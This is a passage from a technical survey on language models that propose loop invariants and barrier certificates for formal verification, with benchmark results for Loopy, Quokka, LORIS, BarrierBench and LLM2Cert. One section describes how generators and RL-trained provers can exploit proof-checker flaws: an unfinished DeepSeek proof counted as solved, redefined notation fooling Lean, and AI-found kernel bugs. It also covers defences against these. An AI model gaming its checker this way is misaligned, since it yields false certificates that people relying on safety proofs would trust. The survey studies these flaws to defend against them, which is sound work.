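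### From a bare "unsat" to a theorem

A controller's proof obligations often go to an SMT solver rather than a proof assistant. If the solver finds a counterexample, it returns the values, and anyone can substitute them into the formula to check them. A bare "unsat", which reports that no counterexample exists, is the weakest evidence a solver can return because it includes nothing to check. Accepting it means trusting the whole solver, including all the simplifications and shortcuts that make it fast.

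Solvers have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, that could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier and has fixed it. Controllers don't use finite field arithmetic, but an engineer who sees only "unsat" can't tell whether a similar bug produced it.

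An "unsat" is better evidence when it comes with a proof log, a record of the reasoning that a small program can replay. Suppose a solver searches thousands of constraints and finds that x ≥ 3, y ≥ 4 and x + y ≤ 6 can't all hold. The search may take a long time, but the log only has to record that adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 7, which contradicts the third. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) names two established systems for such logs, DRAT for purely logical problems and LFSC for SMT solvers. Some tools that verify neural networks can also write proof logs.

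With a log, the solver no longer has to be trusted, but the replay program and its rules do. The script that translates the obligations into the solver's language must also still be trusted, and Kommuru and colleagues warn that this kind of translation is a common source of subtle errors. They add that logs can be large and that checking them can take most of the running time. Solvers also can't always write a complete log for polynomial inequalities, which barrier certificates usually produce.

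The strongest evidence is a theorem checked by a proof assistant's kernel. The theorem can state that the car never hits the lorry, whereas a solver only shows that certain formulas have no solution. Without such a theorem, somebody has to argue on paper that the obligations imply safety, and that argument can be wrong, as it was for Prajna and Jadbabaie's original condition on barrier certificates. No proof log would have revealed that mistake, but anyone trying to derive safety from the condition in a proof assistant would have failed.

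The kernel, the axioms and the definitions in the statement remain in the trusted base. The translation script does not have to be trusted, because the kernel checks that each solved formula is the one the proof needs. However, somebody has to formalise the plant and the theory behind the certificate. LLM2Cert, a system in which language models propose certificates, instead divides the work between a solver and Lean.

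### A generator that keeps trying

People have relied on imperfect checkers for decades without much harm, partly because the people submitting proofs didn't submit very many and weren't looking for flaws in the checker, but neither is true of an automated search.

Suppose a flawed checker wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability e. It rejects n independent bad candidates with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

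1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a checker independently accepts each bad candidate with probability e = 0.0001, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 0.1 per cent for ten bad candidates and 63 per cent for 10,000. Reducing the chance for 10,000 to 1 per cent would require an e of about one in a million.

A checker that can accept invalid invariants is most dangerous when the controller is unsafe. No valid invariant exists in that case, so a search that runs until the checker accepts a candidate can only end in a false certificate. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore ask how many candidates the generator tried.

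The formula assumes that every bad candidate has the same chance, e, of being accepted, whatever happened to the others. Most checkers are deterministic, so a false acceptance depends on whether the generator happens to produce a candidate that triggers a flaw in the checker. If all 10,000 candidates are minor variations on one idea, they will probably all trigger the flaw or all miss it, and the chance of a false acceptance may be well below 63 per cent. But a generator that learns from feedback can become more likely to trigger the flaw as it goes on. If e starts at 0.0001 and doubles after every 2,000 attempts, the chance of a false acceptance within 10,000 attempts is 99.8 per cent.

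Training can teach a model to exploit flaws in the checker without anybody intending it. Models that write Lean proofs often learn by reinforcement, with the checker's verdict as the reward. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, GasStationManager (2025) argues that enough exploration will find any flaw in the checker. The model then exploits the flaw because that raises its score, and nobody gets a warning.

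Something like this had just happened with DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One of its published proofs was for the statement that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The proof relied on "apply?", a command that asks Lean to suggest a next step but doesn't complete any part of the proof. Because of a bug, Lean left the theorem out of its records without reporting an error, and DeepSeek's pipeline counted the problem as solved. The statement is true, but the model had learned a trick that might work just as well on a false one.

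Running the kernel again would not have exposed it. Rute (2025) points out in *A better Lean checker* that lean4checker, the standard tool for rechecking a Lean project, doesn't confirm that the expected theorem is present. If Lean has dropped the theorem, the tool finds no errors in what remains.

GasStationManager suggests planting false statements among the training problems, so that a "proof" of one reveals a flaw. This takes little effort and is worth doing, although discarding the models that "prove" false statements might leave those that have learned to avoid the traps. Rute adds that a model may not attempt a statement that is obviously false. For controllers, the natural trap is a controller that crashes only in rare conditions, since a search that gets it certified has exposed a flaw in the checker.

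GasStationManager also asked two language models of the time, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read the DeepSeek proof without using Lean. Both noticed the unfinished step, but both also rejected a different, valid proof. This kind of reading can therefore help flag suspect proofs, but it can't establish whether they are valid.

### Flaws in Lean and the defences against them

The simplest way to fool Lean is to redefine notation, which requires no bug. Rute gives a two-line file that redefines the plus sign on whole numbers to mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true under the new definition. Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, and lean4checker reports no errors.

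The certifier can defend against this by writing the statement itself and having the generator supply only the proof. Lean's official guidance recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, the certifier supplies a challenge file with the statement, a list of theorems to prove and a list of permitted axioms. The tool checks that the generator's solution proves those theorems as stated, so it would catch both the redefined plus sign and the missing DeepSeek theorem.

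The list of axioms matters because Lean lets authors add their own and accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator's example configuration permits only three standard axioms. This also rules out a shortcut called native_decide, which runs a calculation as compiled code and takes the result as proved, so the compiler must also be trusted. GasStationManager found native_decide in 11 benchmark solutions by another model, Kimina-Prover. The one solution described used it harmlessly, to count a small set.

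Proofs that depend on compiled code need more scrutiny, because a flaw in that code can make a checker accept an invalid proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as correct. The flaw was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, and the firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

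Lean proof files can also run arbitrary code while Lean processes them. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that such code could use to get any statement accepted, even a false one. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the attack works only if the code runs in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was unaffected because it runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data and checks that data separately, which is how the de Bruijn design is meant to be used.

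The next bug, fixed six days later, also got past comparator. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel discarded unused parameters when it processed certain nested data types, without first checking that they were valid. An invalid expression hidden in one of those parameters could be used to prove any statement.

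The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda examined the discarded parameters, but an unrelated bug made it accept the hidden expression. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes the episode as a deliberate demonstration by Kumar, whose company uses a checker that has itself been verified. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such cases. He commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

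A second checker helps a great deal if its faults differ from the first's, but adds almost nothing if both have the same flaw. If two checkers each accept one bad candidate in 10,000, independently, only one in 100 million gets past both, and the chance of a false acceptance after 10,000 attempts is 0.01 per cent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, so that its correctness can be proved, and proves parts of the kernel correct. Yet this checker shared the official kernel's Collatz bug, because Carneiro had carried over that kernel's treatment of these data types.

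The Kernel Arena gives some idea of how often faults in different checkers coincide. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers for Lean and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one, and six of those accepted the same proof, although some of the six are variants of each other. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but the proofs cover only known attacks.

It also makes sense to keep the second checker out of the search. If the generator receives only the first checker's verdicts, it has no feedback for learning to produce certificates that both checkers wrongly accept. A certifier can run a current version of the second checker once, on the final certificate.

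*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether all this will be enough. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish a flawed machine-written proof that passes comparator and takes expert readers at least 48 hours to see through. Thomas bets against it, though he also expects more soundness bugs. He argues that such tricks fail when people examine them in other ways. For example, if someone writes out the malformed data type from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel.

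Someone certifying a controller can also restrict what the generator submits. All these exploits needed the freedom to write Lean code, but an invariant such as v² ≤ 2bd is only a formula. The certifier can therefore accept only a list of polynomial coefficients and produce the obligations and the proof with their own scripts. The coefficients might still trigger a bug in the solver, but they can't redefine the plus sign or run code next to the kernel.

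## Language models as a source of loop invariants for programs

Most tests of pairing an untrusted generator with a trusted checker have used ordinary software, where the hard part is finding loop invariants. A loop invariant is an inductive invariant in which each step is one pass through the loop. It has to imply the target, which is usually an assertion, meaning a condition the programmer expects to be true at some point in the program.

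Researchers call the usual method guess and check. A language model receives the program and the assertion in a prompt and proposes formulas as loop invariants. A verifier checks them, and the next prompt lists the ones that failed. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes this process for the C verifier ESBMC, which keeps the guesses that pass and uses them to strengthen its own proof.

### Houdini and Loopy

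Language models are better at producing the parts of an invariant than the whole. Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) observed this with GPT-4 in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, so they built Loopy, a tool that collects the parts from many answers and filters them with an older algorithm called Houdini.

The loop that moves n units from x to y, one at a time, shows how the filter works. At the start x is n (which is not negative) and y is 0, the loop runs while x is positive, and the assertion is that y equals n at the end. Suppose the model gives two answers:

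- x + y = n and y = 0
- x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1

Both are wrong, since y keeps growing. Houdini pools all four formulas. It tests whether each one is true at the start and whether it is still true after one pass through the loop, assuming the whole pool was true before that pass.

1. In the first round "y = 0" fails, because one pass makes y equal to 1, so Houdini deletes it. "y ≤ 1" survives, but only because the pool still included "y = 0".
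2. In the second round y can be 1 before the pass and 2 after it, so Houdini deletes "y ≤ 1" as well.
3. In the third round "x + y = n" and "x ≥ 0" both pass. The loop ends when x is no longer positive, so x is then 0 and y is n, which proves the assertion.

Neither answer contained both of the surviving formulas. Kamath and colleagues report a similar case in which the model produced the three necessary parts but never all in one answer.

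Houdini never has to reconsider a deletion. A formula that fails when all the others are assumed would also fail with fewer assumptions, so it can't belong to any valid selection from the pool. Each unsuccessful round removes at least one formula, so a pool of 20 needs at most 20 calls to the checker, while trying every selection could take more than a million.

Kamath and colleagues tested Loopy on 469 single-loop C programs, using the C verifier Frama-C to check the invariants. They allowed 15 attempts per program with GPT-4.

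| Method | Programs solved (of 469) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a basic prompt | 237 |
| GPT-4 with detailed instructions | 293 |
| The same, with Houdini | 383 |
| The same, with some attempts spent on repairing failed guesses | 398 |
| UAutomizer, a conventional tool | 430 |
| UAutomizer and Loopy together | 461 |

Houdini raised the number of programs solved by 90 without further calls to the model. It also narrowed the gap between models, with the weaker GPT-3.5 solving 370 programs when Houdini was used. UAutomizer still solved more programs than Loopy and was much faster, taking 23 seconds per program on a sample of 50, compared with 186 for Loopy. But each tool solved programs that the other could not, and of 169 programs with arrays or pointers, Loopy solved 127 and UAutomizer only 12.

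Houdini can delete formulas, but it can't write new ones or join two with "or". This accounts for most of Loopy's failures. Of the 61 programs for which Loopy found no adequate invariant, 44 needed an "or", typically because the loop behaves one way at first and another way later. Later tools keep Houdini and add to it. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (2026) uses Houdini on the model's guesses and lets the model call a conventional solver for a short run, starting from the invariants already proved.

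### Testing whether a guess helps

An invariant can be correct but not help prove the desired property. *INVBENCH* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the goal is to show that a variable x never equals 145. "x is positive" is true in that program but doesn't help. "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" is also true, and it proves the goal because 145 leaves a remainder of 5.

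Their test therefore sends two queries to an existing verifier, usually UAutomizer:

1. Is the guess true on every run of the program?
2. Is the target true if the verifier assumes the guess?

If both answers are yes, the target is proved. If the second answer is no, the target is false whether or not the guess is right, because assuming the guess can only rule out runs, and a run that breaks the target remains. Any other combination is inconclusive. The two queries run in parallel to save time. The guess doesn't have to be inductive by itself, because UAutomizer can look for the missing parts.

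The first version of this work, InvBench, used 226 programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. It found that verifiers based on language models had no significant advantage over UAutomizer. The best of seven models, OpenAI's o3, gave a correct invariant for 40 per cent of the easier programs and sped up verification for 28 per cent. Verification was on average 1.37 times as fast for the programs it sped up, and 1.09 times as fast across all the easier programs. No model sped up verification for more than one of the 113 harder programs.

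The design of the test explains part of this result. Wei and colleagues chose only programs that UAutomizer could solve within ten minutes, so no other tool could solve more of them. They also counted the time the model took to write its answer, which left little chance of a speedup on programs that UAutomizer solves in a few seconds. The programs were also long. The harder ones averaged 62 lines, compared with 22 to 27 in the sets that earlier tools had used, and many had several loops, arrays or pointers. Loopy solved 50 of the harder programs in ten minutes. Another tool, LaM4Inv, solved none, possibly because it needs undocumented preparation steps.

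Two further experiments suggest that the approach can work but the guessed invariants were too weak. When Wei and colleagues gave UAutomizer the invariants it had found on an earlier run, it ran 1.86 times as fast on average, so good invariants do save time. They also ran LEMUR, which adds a language model to UAutomizer, on 50 programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes, and LEMUR solved 12 of them.

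Later versions of the project are called *Quokka*. *Quokka*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 866 programs and nine models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also presents the two-query test as a standalone verifier that takes one guess from the model and does not try to repair it, and reports that this verifier beats earlier ones based on language models.

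With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 681 of the 866 programs within 60 seconds, including 21 that UAutomizer could not solve alone in that time. Within 500 seconds it solved 710, including only one that UAutomizer could not solve alone in that time. The drop from 21 to one is weak evidence about the model, because UAutomizer can solve these programs given enough time. These results show a gain in speed, and LEMUR's 12 programs remain the better evidence that a language model can extend what a verifier can prove.

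Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the 60-second count from 681 to 730, while asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to 609, probably because the longer answers took more time. About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's failures were timeouts, and the verifier refuted the guess in only one in ten. By this point, the verifier's speed limited the results at least as much as the model's accuracy did.

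### Feedback on the model's reasoning

Quokka gives the model one attempt. Most tools report failures back to the model, but models make poor use of a plain error message. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked GPT-4o to repair 420 wrong invariants. It repaired 6 per cent when the prompt included the condition that had failed, and 16 per cent when the prompt also included the variable values that broke it.

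The tool LORIS checks the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a loop in which a counter j runs from 1 to m and a variable a, which starts at 0, goes up or down by 1 on each pass. The goal is to show that a ends between −m and m.

The model proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, and that *j* is at least 1. Both statements are true and inductive, but they don't prove the goal because they don't limit how large *j* can be when the loop ends. When told only that the invariants were insufficient, the model replaced the first one with the goal itself, which is not inductive.

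LORIS instead has the model write out a proof of the step that failed. In this case the model wrote that j is m + 1 when the loop ends. A second session of the model translates each step of the proof into a logical formula, here "if j > m then j = m + 1", and an SMT solver checks it. The solver rejected this formula because j could be m + 2. LORIS then quotes the faulty step in the next prompt, along with the reason it doesn't follow. The model added the missing condition, that j is at most m + 1, and the proof passed the check.

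Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs, using GPT-4.1 as the model. It solved 445 of them at least once, and 93.1 per cent of all runs succeeded. LaM4Inv, which reports counterexamples to the model, solved 414, and Clause2Inv, which has the model write small clauses and then combines them, solved 409. The model's first attempt never succeeded on 140 of the 445 programs, so solving those depended on the feedback. LORIS took 56 seconds per success, compared with 12 for Clause2Inv, and each LORIS success cost about four cents.

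The translation into formulas is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A mistranslation can make the model try to fix an error that doesn't exist, but it can't make LORIS accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the final answer. LORIS also helps less when the model has misinterpreted the program as a whole. In one failure, the model treated an unreachable branch of the loop as reachable and kept trying to repair conditions for it.

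*LimICE* (2026) gives the model more guidance in a different way, by building the invariant as a sequence of lemmas that provide information about the proof's progress.

### Calling the model last

Many loops can be verified without a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) presents VerIbmc, a system that calls a language model only after methods that need less computation have failed. It first runs ESBMC on the unchanged program. If that is inconclusive, it lists every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant in the program, and keeps those that ESBMC proves inductive. If these don't prove the assertion, it prompts a language model, and the prompt includes what it has proved and disproved so far.

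VerIbmc also splits wrong guesses into parts. Consider a program in which x starts at 1 and y can start at any value. The loop runs while x is at most 10, and each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y is below 10 when the loop ends. A model might guess the invariant "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The claim that y = 0 is false because y can start at any value, but the rest of the guess is inductive and is enough to prove the goal. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0.

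Unlike Houdini, VerIbmc tests each part without assuming the others. It can therefore reject parts that are inductive only together, such as "x ≥ 0" and "y ≥ 1" in Bradley's loop, unless the model proposes a complete invariant in one answer.

Pirzada and colleagues used 499 programs and five models with downloadable weights, which ran on their own server. This matters to companies that can't send their source code to an outside service. The best combination, with the model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431, while CPAchecker, the strongest conventional tool they ran, solved 282. They did not test UAutomizer, so the margin over the best conventional tool may be smaller. Taking all their models and settings together, the 499 programs divide as follows:

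- ESBMC solved 114 unaided.
- The list of simple comparisons was enough for another 75.
- 248 needed a language model.
- 62 remained unsolved.

The comparisons helped weak models most. With the full system, which also splits wrong guesses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 342 programs instead of 307. GPT-OSS-120B improved only from 428 to 431, which is within the variation between runs. On the four benchmark sets common to all three systems, VerIbmc solved 346 programs, compared with 351 for LORIS and 356 for Clause2Inv, both of which used commercial models.

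The programs used for these counts are public, so the language models may have seen some of them, or even their invariants, in training. Also, 14 of the 431 proofs hold only if integers can grow without limit. Integers on a real computer overflow, so these proofs, though correct for an idealized model of the program, may not hold for the program itself. A certifier faces the same problem with a car, because the equations may not match how the car behaves.

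Pirzada and colleagues also tried putting ESBMC's raw counterexamples into the prompt. This didn't help and often made smaller models perform worse, perhaps because the prompt was longer. A short list of disproved formulas worked as well.

### What carries over to controllers

Guess and check works for any system whose checker can test a proposed set of states. Houdini's reasoning requires only that assuming fewer conditions never makes another one easier to prove, which holds for conditions on a car's speed and gap as well as for those on program variables. Checking the steps of a model's argument should also carry over to controllers, since a solver can test algebra about stopping distances too.

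In all these experiments, the prompt contained a few dozen lines of code that show how every variable changes. In a system with a learned controller, only the plant's equations are that readable.

Loops also run in discrete steps and mostly add and compare whole numbers, which SMT solvers handle well. A car moves continuously, and even v² ≤ 2bd contains a square and a product. Such terms are also hard for solvers when they appear in programs. CPAchecker solved 8 of 50 programs with non-linear arithmetic, although VerIbmc solved 41 using a language model's guesses. Wei and colleagues describe a program in which two variables start at zero and both grow by 1 on every pass. The model correctly guessed that the two are always equal, but the program also contained fifth and sixth powers, and the solver ran out of time trying to prove the guess.

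A wrong barrier certificate from a language model may also contain less that can be reused than a wrong loop invariant. The invariants that worked in Loopy had about four parts on average, each with about two variables, so a failed answer often included a useful part. A barrier certificate is usually a single formula. If a model proposes v² ≤ 3bd for the braking car, deleting parts of it won't help, because the 3 has to be changed to a 2.

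## Language models as a source of invariants for physical systems

For a physical system, a language model usually has to get a whole formula right, and the checker has to handle differential equations as well as discrete steps. Three studies have tested this in detail. Two had the model write barrier certificates, and the third had it write complete proofs for KeYmaera X.

### BarrierBench

Taheri and colleagues collected 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, a controller has to set some inputs, so the language model must also write the controller, as a formula for each input in terms of the state.

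Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program searches a database of solved systems for ones with the same basic features, such as the number of variables and the shape of the unsafe set. A language model picks the closest match, whose certificate goes into the prompt as an example, with a warning not to copy it.
2. The model proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller.
3. A program tests the barrier conditions at 5,000 points. Of these, 30 per cent are starting states, 30 per cent are unsafe states and the rest come from the whole state space. One violation is enough to reject the candidate.
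4. An SMT solver looks for counterexamples among all the states. If there are none, the system counts as solved and joins the database.

After a failure, the next prompt lists the conditions that failed. The model first adjusts the coefficients, which would fix v² ≤ 3bd in the car example. If two adjustments don't help, it may change the terms too, and after four it starts again with a different kind of formula. It gets up to five starts.

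With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 systems, and with the full procedure it solved 90. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46.

Most of Claude's gain came from the extra attempts. Its first attempt in the full procedure, which had the retrieved example but no feedback, solved 49 systems, only eight more than the single prompt. The other 41 systems it solved needed at least one more attempt. Taheri and colleagues did not test repeating the single prompt, so it's unclear how much of the gain from extra attempts is due to the feedback and how much to having more tries.

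Many of the systems are also fairly easy. In one with four variables, the starting states lie within 0.3 of the origin and the unsafe states lie more than 2.5 from it. The model's certificate is a sphere of radius 2, and its controller pushes each variable back towards zero. This works because every variable has its own input and the inputs have no limits. A car with such inputs could change its gap to the lorry directly, without braking. An ordinary car with unlimited braking force would also be easy to certify, because it would have no stopping distance.

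The ten systems that Claude did not solve have complicated nonlinear dynamics, some with both trigonometric and exponential terms. SMT solvers often can't handle such terms, so the procedure sometimes replaces them with polynomial approximations. The proof then applies to a slightly different system, unless it also accounts for the approximation error.

### LLM2Cert and its running example

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, assembled a harder collection of systems and added Lean as a second checker. They started from 233 published systems, including the 100 in BarrierBench, and removed duplicates, close variants and systems that were simpler than they looked. They kept only 32 of the BarrierBench systems, and removed most of the others because the controller could cancel the difficult terms or the extra variables hardly interacted with the rest.

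The final collection has 105 systems. Eighty come from the literature, 11 are extended versions of published systems, and 14 are new and have between five and ten variables. Sixty-seven of the tasks are about safety or finding an invariant set, and the other 38 are about stability, meaning that the system stays near a resting point or returns to it. A stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles a barrier certificate but has its minimum at the resting point and must not rise as the system moves.

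GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. A program writes out the proof obligations and tests them at sample points, as in BarrierBench. Each obligation then goes either straight to Lean or first to SMT solvers with a 30-second limit. The solvers' unresolved obligations go on to Lean if time runs out or if the solver dReal returns "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution, but the original may or may not have one.

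The language model has up to six rounds and 15 minutes to prove a fixed statement in Lean, and an audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or non-standard axioms. Each system gets at most five candidates and 40 minutes in total.

Cao and colleagues follow one system through the whole process. It has two variables, which change at these rates:

- x₁ changes at the rate x₂ + u₀.
- x₂ changes at the rate −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

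The controller sets u₀ and u₁, each between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and states within 1 of the point (2, 2) are unsafe.

The model proposed the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), which pushes both variables towards zero. With the signs changed to match the convention used so far, its certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the invariant is a disc of radius 1. (The program had rejected the model's first answer because it began with "B =" instead of giving only the expression.) This produces four obligations:

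1. The controller respects its limits. A fraction of the form x/(1 + x²) always lies between −½ and ½, and the solver cvc5 returned "unsat".
2. Every starting state is in the disc. This holds because 0.6 is less than 1, and the solver Z3 returned "unsat".
3. No unsafe state is in the disc. The point (2, 2) is about 2.83 from the origin, so the nearest unsafe state is about 1.83 away. Z3 returned "unsat" again.
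4. B is falling everywhere on the edge of the disc, where B = 0.

The fourth obligation contains the cosine, and none of the four solvers could settle it. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines. dReal does, but it needs explicit bounds on the variables, and this system's state space is the whole plane. cvc5 ran out of time. A person might have made dReal usable by adding the bounds −1 and 1, which hold for both variables on the circle, but the program sent the obligation to Lean unchanged.

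Working out the rate at which B falls on the circle gives

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The Lean proof shows that this is always positive:

- A cosine is never below −1, so the last term is never negative and the proof can drop it.
- On the circle x₁² is at most 1, so 1 + x₁² is at most 2 and the first term is at least x₁². In the same way the second term is at least x₂². Together they come to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1.
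- The bracket in the third term lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½. The third term is therefore at least −0.7.

So B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The solvers had been unable to handle the cosine, but the proof uses only the fact that the cosine is never below −1. The model's first proof attempt used an incomplete lemma name and its second applied a lemma wrongly, but Lean accepted the third.

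### The LLM2Cert results

The full system verified 81 of the 105 systems:

| Set-up | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

For the first row, Cao and colleagues counted the systems that had succeeded without feedback rather than running a separate experiment. These successes probably came from runs with both checkers, which would explain why one candidate did better than several candidates with only one checker. If so, the second checker mattered at least as much as the chance to try again.

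LLM2Cert succeeded on 52 of the 67 safety and invariance tasks, about the same rate as on the whole collection. It also verified eight of the ten systems that BarrierBench's procedure had left unsolved, though it used a newer language model.

At least one of the 105 problems has no solution under the conditions that Cao and colleagues set, so the best possible score is at most 104. This problem is Sogokon and colleagues' example of a safe system with no polynomial barrier certificate, and under these conditions no other formula works either. The origin is a starting state on the edge of the unsafe region, so B must be zero there because it is continuous. The conditions then require B to be falling at the origin, but the system is at rest there, so B cannot change.

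Most of the 24 failures were unfinished proofs rather than bad certificates. Eighteen systems reached the Lean stage but did not get a complete proof, and the other six had no usable candidate in time. The program confirmed a counterexample in only three of the 24.

The results called "verified" rest mostly on solvers, not on proofs checked by Lean's kernel. Of the 296 obligations in the 81 certificates, 253 (about 85 per cent) rest on a solver's "unsat" and 43 on Lean proofs. Fifty-two of the certificates have no obligation that went to Lean. The kernel does check the general theorems that connect the obligations to safety or stability, but the solvers and the program that translates the obligations for them remain in the trusted base.

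Cao and colleagues also tried to prove all the obligations of the 81 certificates in Lean. They succeeded for 64, taking nearly ten minutes per certificate on average. The solvers alone verified 59, at about four seconds each. These covered all 41 polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40, and raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes added just one. Ten minutes is a short time for a certificate that only has to be produced once, so a certifier could reasonably insist on Lean proofs wherever the model can find them.

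Finding those proofs depends heavily on the error messages. The model's first Lean proof failed for 26 obligations. It repaired one of these proofs when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when given a message that classified the error, located it and suggested lemmas with similar names.

### Predators and prey in KeYmaera X

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write whole proofs about hybrid systems, in which a controller makes discrete decisions and the plant moves continuously between them. They treat most of their examples as games against the environment, where a proof shows that the controller can keep the system safe whatever the environment does.

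A KeYmaera X proof script lists the logical rules to apply and the formulas to use with them, including the invariant. GPT-5 first describes the game and who controls what, then writes a script for KeYmaera X to run. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises its findings so far and suggests what to try next, and the next prompt includes this summary.

GPT-5 proved all five of the systems that Kabra and colleagues tried when the prompt included the summaries, and two when it instead listed every earlier script and its result. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none, but Kabra and colleagues had designed the examples to be difficult. Five examples are too few to measure the benefit of summaries precisely, though the result fits with LLM2Cert, where the form of the feedback also mattered.

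Each system had a budget of eight runs and $24, and costs ranged from about $6 to $16. One of the five systems concerns cooling a nuclear plant. An expert needed three days to prove it by hand, while GPT-5's runs took less than an hour and a half and cost about $13.

Their fullest example is about a forest department that looks after x prey and y predators. The prey change at the rate x(α − βy) and the predators at the rate y(δx − γ), where α, β, γ and δ are positive constants. Prey therefore multiply when there are few predators, and predators multiply when there are many prey. The department must keep x above x_min and y above y_min. It can add animals but not remove them, and it has no control over how long it must wait before it can act again.

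Left alone, the populations normally rise and fall in cycles, which may take them below the minimums. The exception is at the balance point, x = γ/δ and y = α/β, where both populations stay constant. The department's strategy is to add exactly enough animals to reach this point.

GPT-5's loop invariant says that x lies between x_min and γ/δ, and that y lies between y_min and α/β. It also records some facts about the constants. The invariant is a rectangle with the balance point at its top right corner, and it meets the three conditions:

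- The proof assumes that the populations start inside the rectangle.
- A round that begins in the rectangle also ends there. Since x is at most γ/δ, the number of prey to add, γ/δ − x, is never negative, and the same is true of the predators. Both populations are then at the balance point, and they stay there however long the round lasts.
- Neither population is below its minimum anywhere in the rectangle.

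The safety property mentions only the minimums. GPT-5 was given the upper limits as starting assumptions and had to infer that they must hold again at the start of every round. Without them, the invariant would include states with too many prey. The predators would then multiply and the prey could crash, and the department would have no way to remove the surplus prey first.

The rectangle is an invariant only when the department follows its strategy, just as v² ≤ 2bd is an invariant only under full braking. If there are fewer predators than α/β and nobody intervenes, the prey population grows and eventually passes the rectangle's right-hand edge.

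The strategy also has to be exact, which may be impossible if the balance point is not a whole number of animals. If the department miscounts by one animal, the populations circle the balance point and eventually leave the rectangle. They may still stay above the minimums if these are low enough, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

The finished script is 49 lines long. KeYmaera X's most common rule for differential equations does not directly show that the balance lasts, so GPT-5 used a less common one that suits equations such as x = γ/δ. The script sends the remaining arithmetic to Z3, so, as in LLM2Cert, the trusted base includes an SMT solver even though a proof assistant checks the overall argument.

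Another of the five examples resembles the braking car. A train must stop before a given point, using an ordinary brake and an air brake that takes effect gradually. The proof assumes that the distance left is initially more than v²/2b, where b is the deceleration from the ordinary brake. This is the same condition as for the car. The air brake and the resistance to motion can only help the train stop, so a cautious strategy can ignore them.

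### Comparison with other ways of finding certificates

Sum-of-squares programming is the standard way to search for barrier certificates. The user fixes the form of B, for instance a polynomial of degree four, and an optimiser looks for coefficients that let each barrier condition be expressed as some polynomial being a sum of squares. A sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1.

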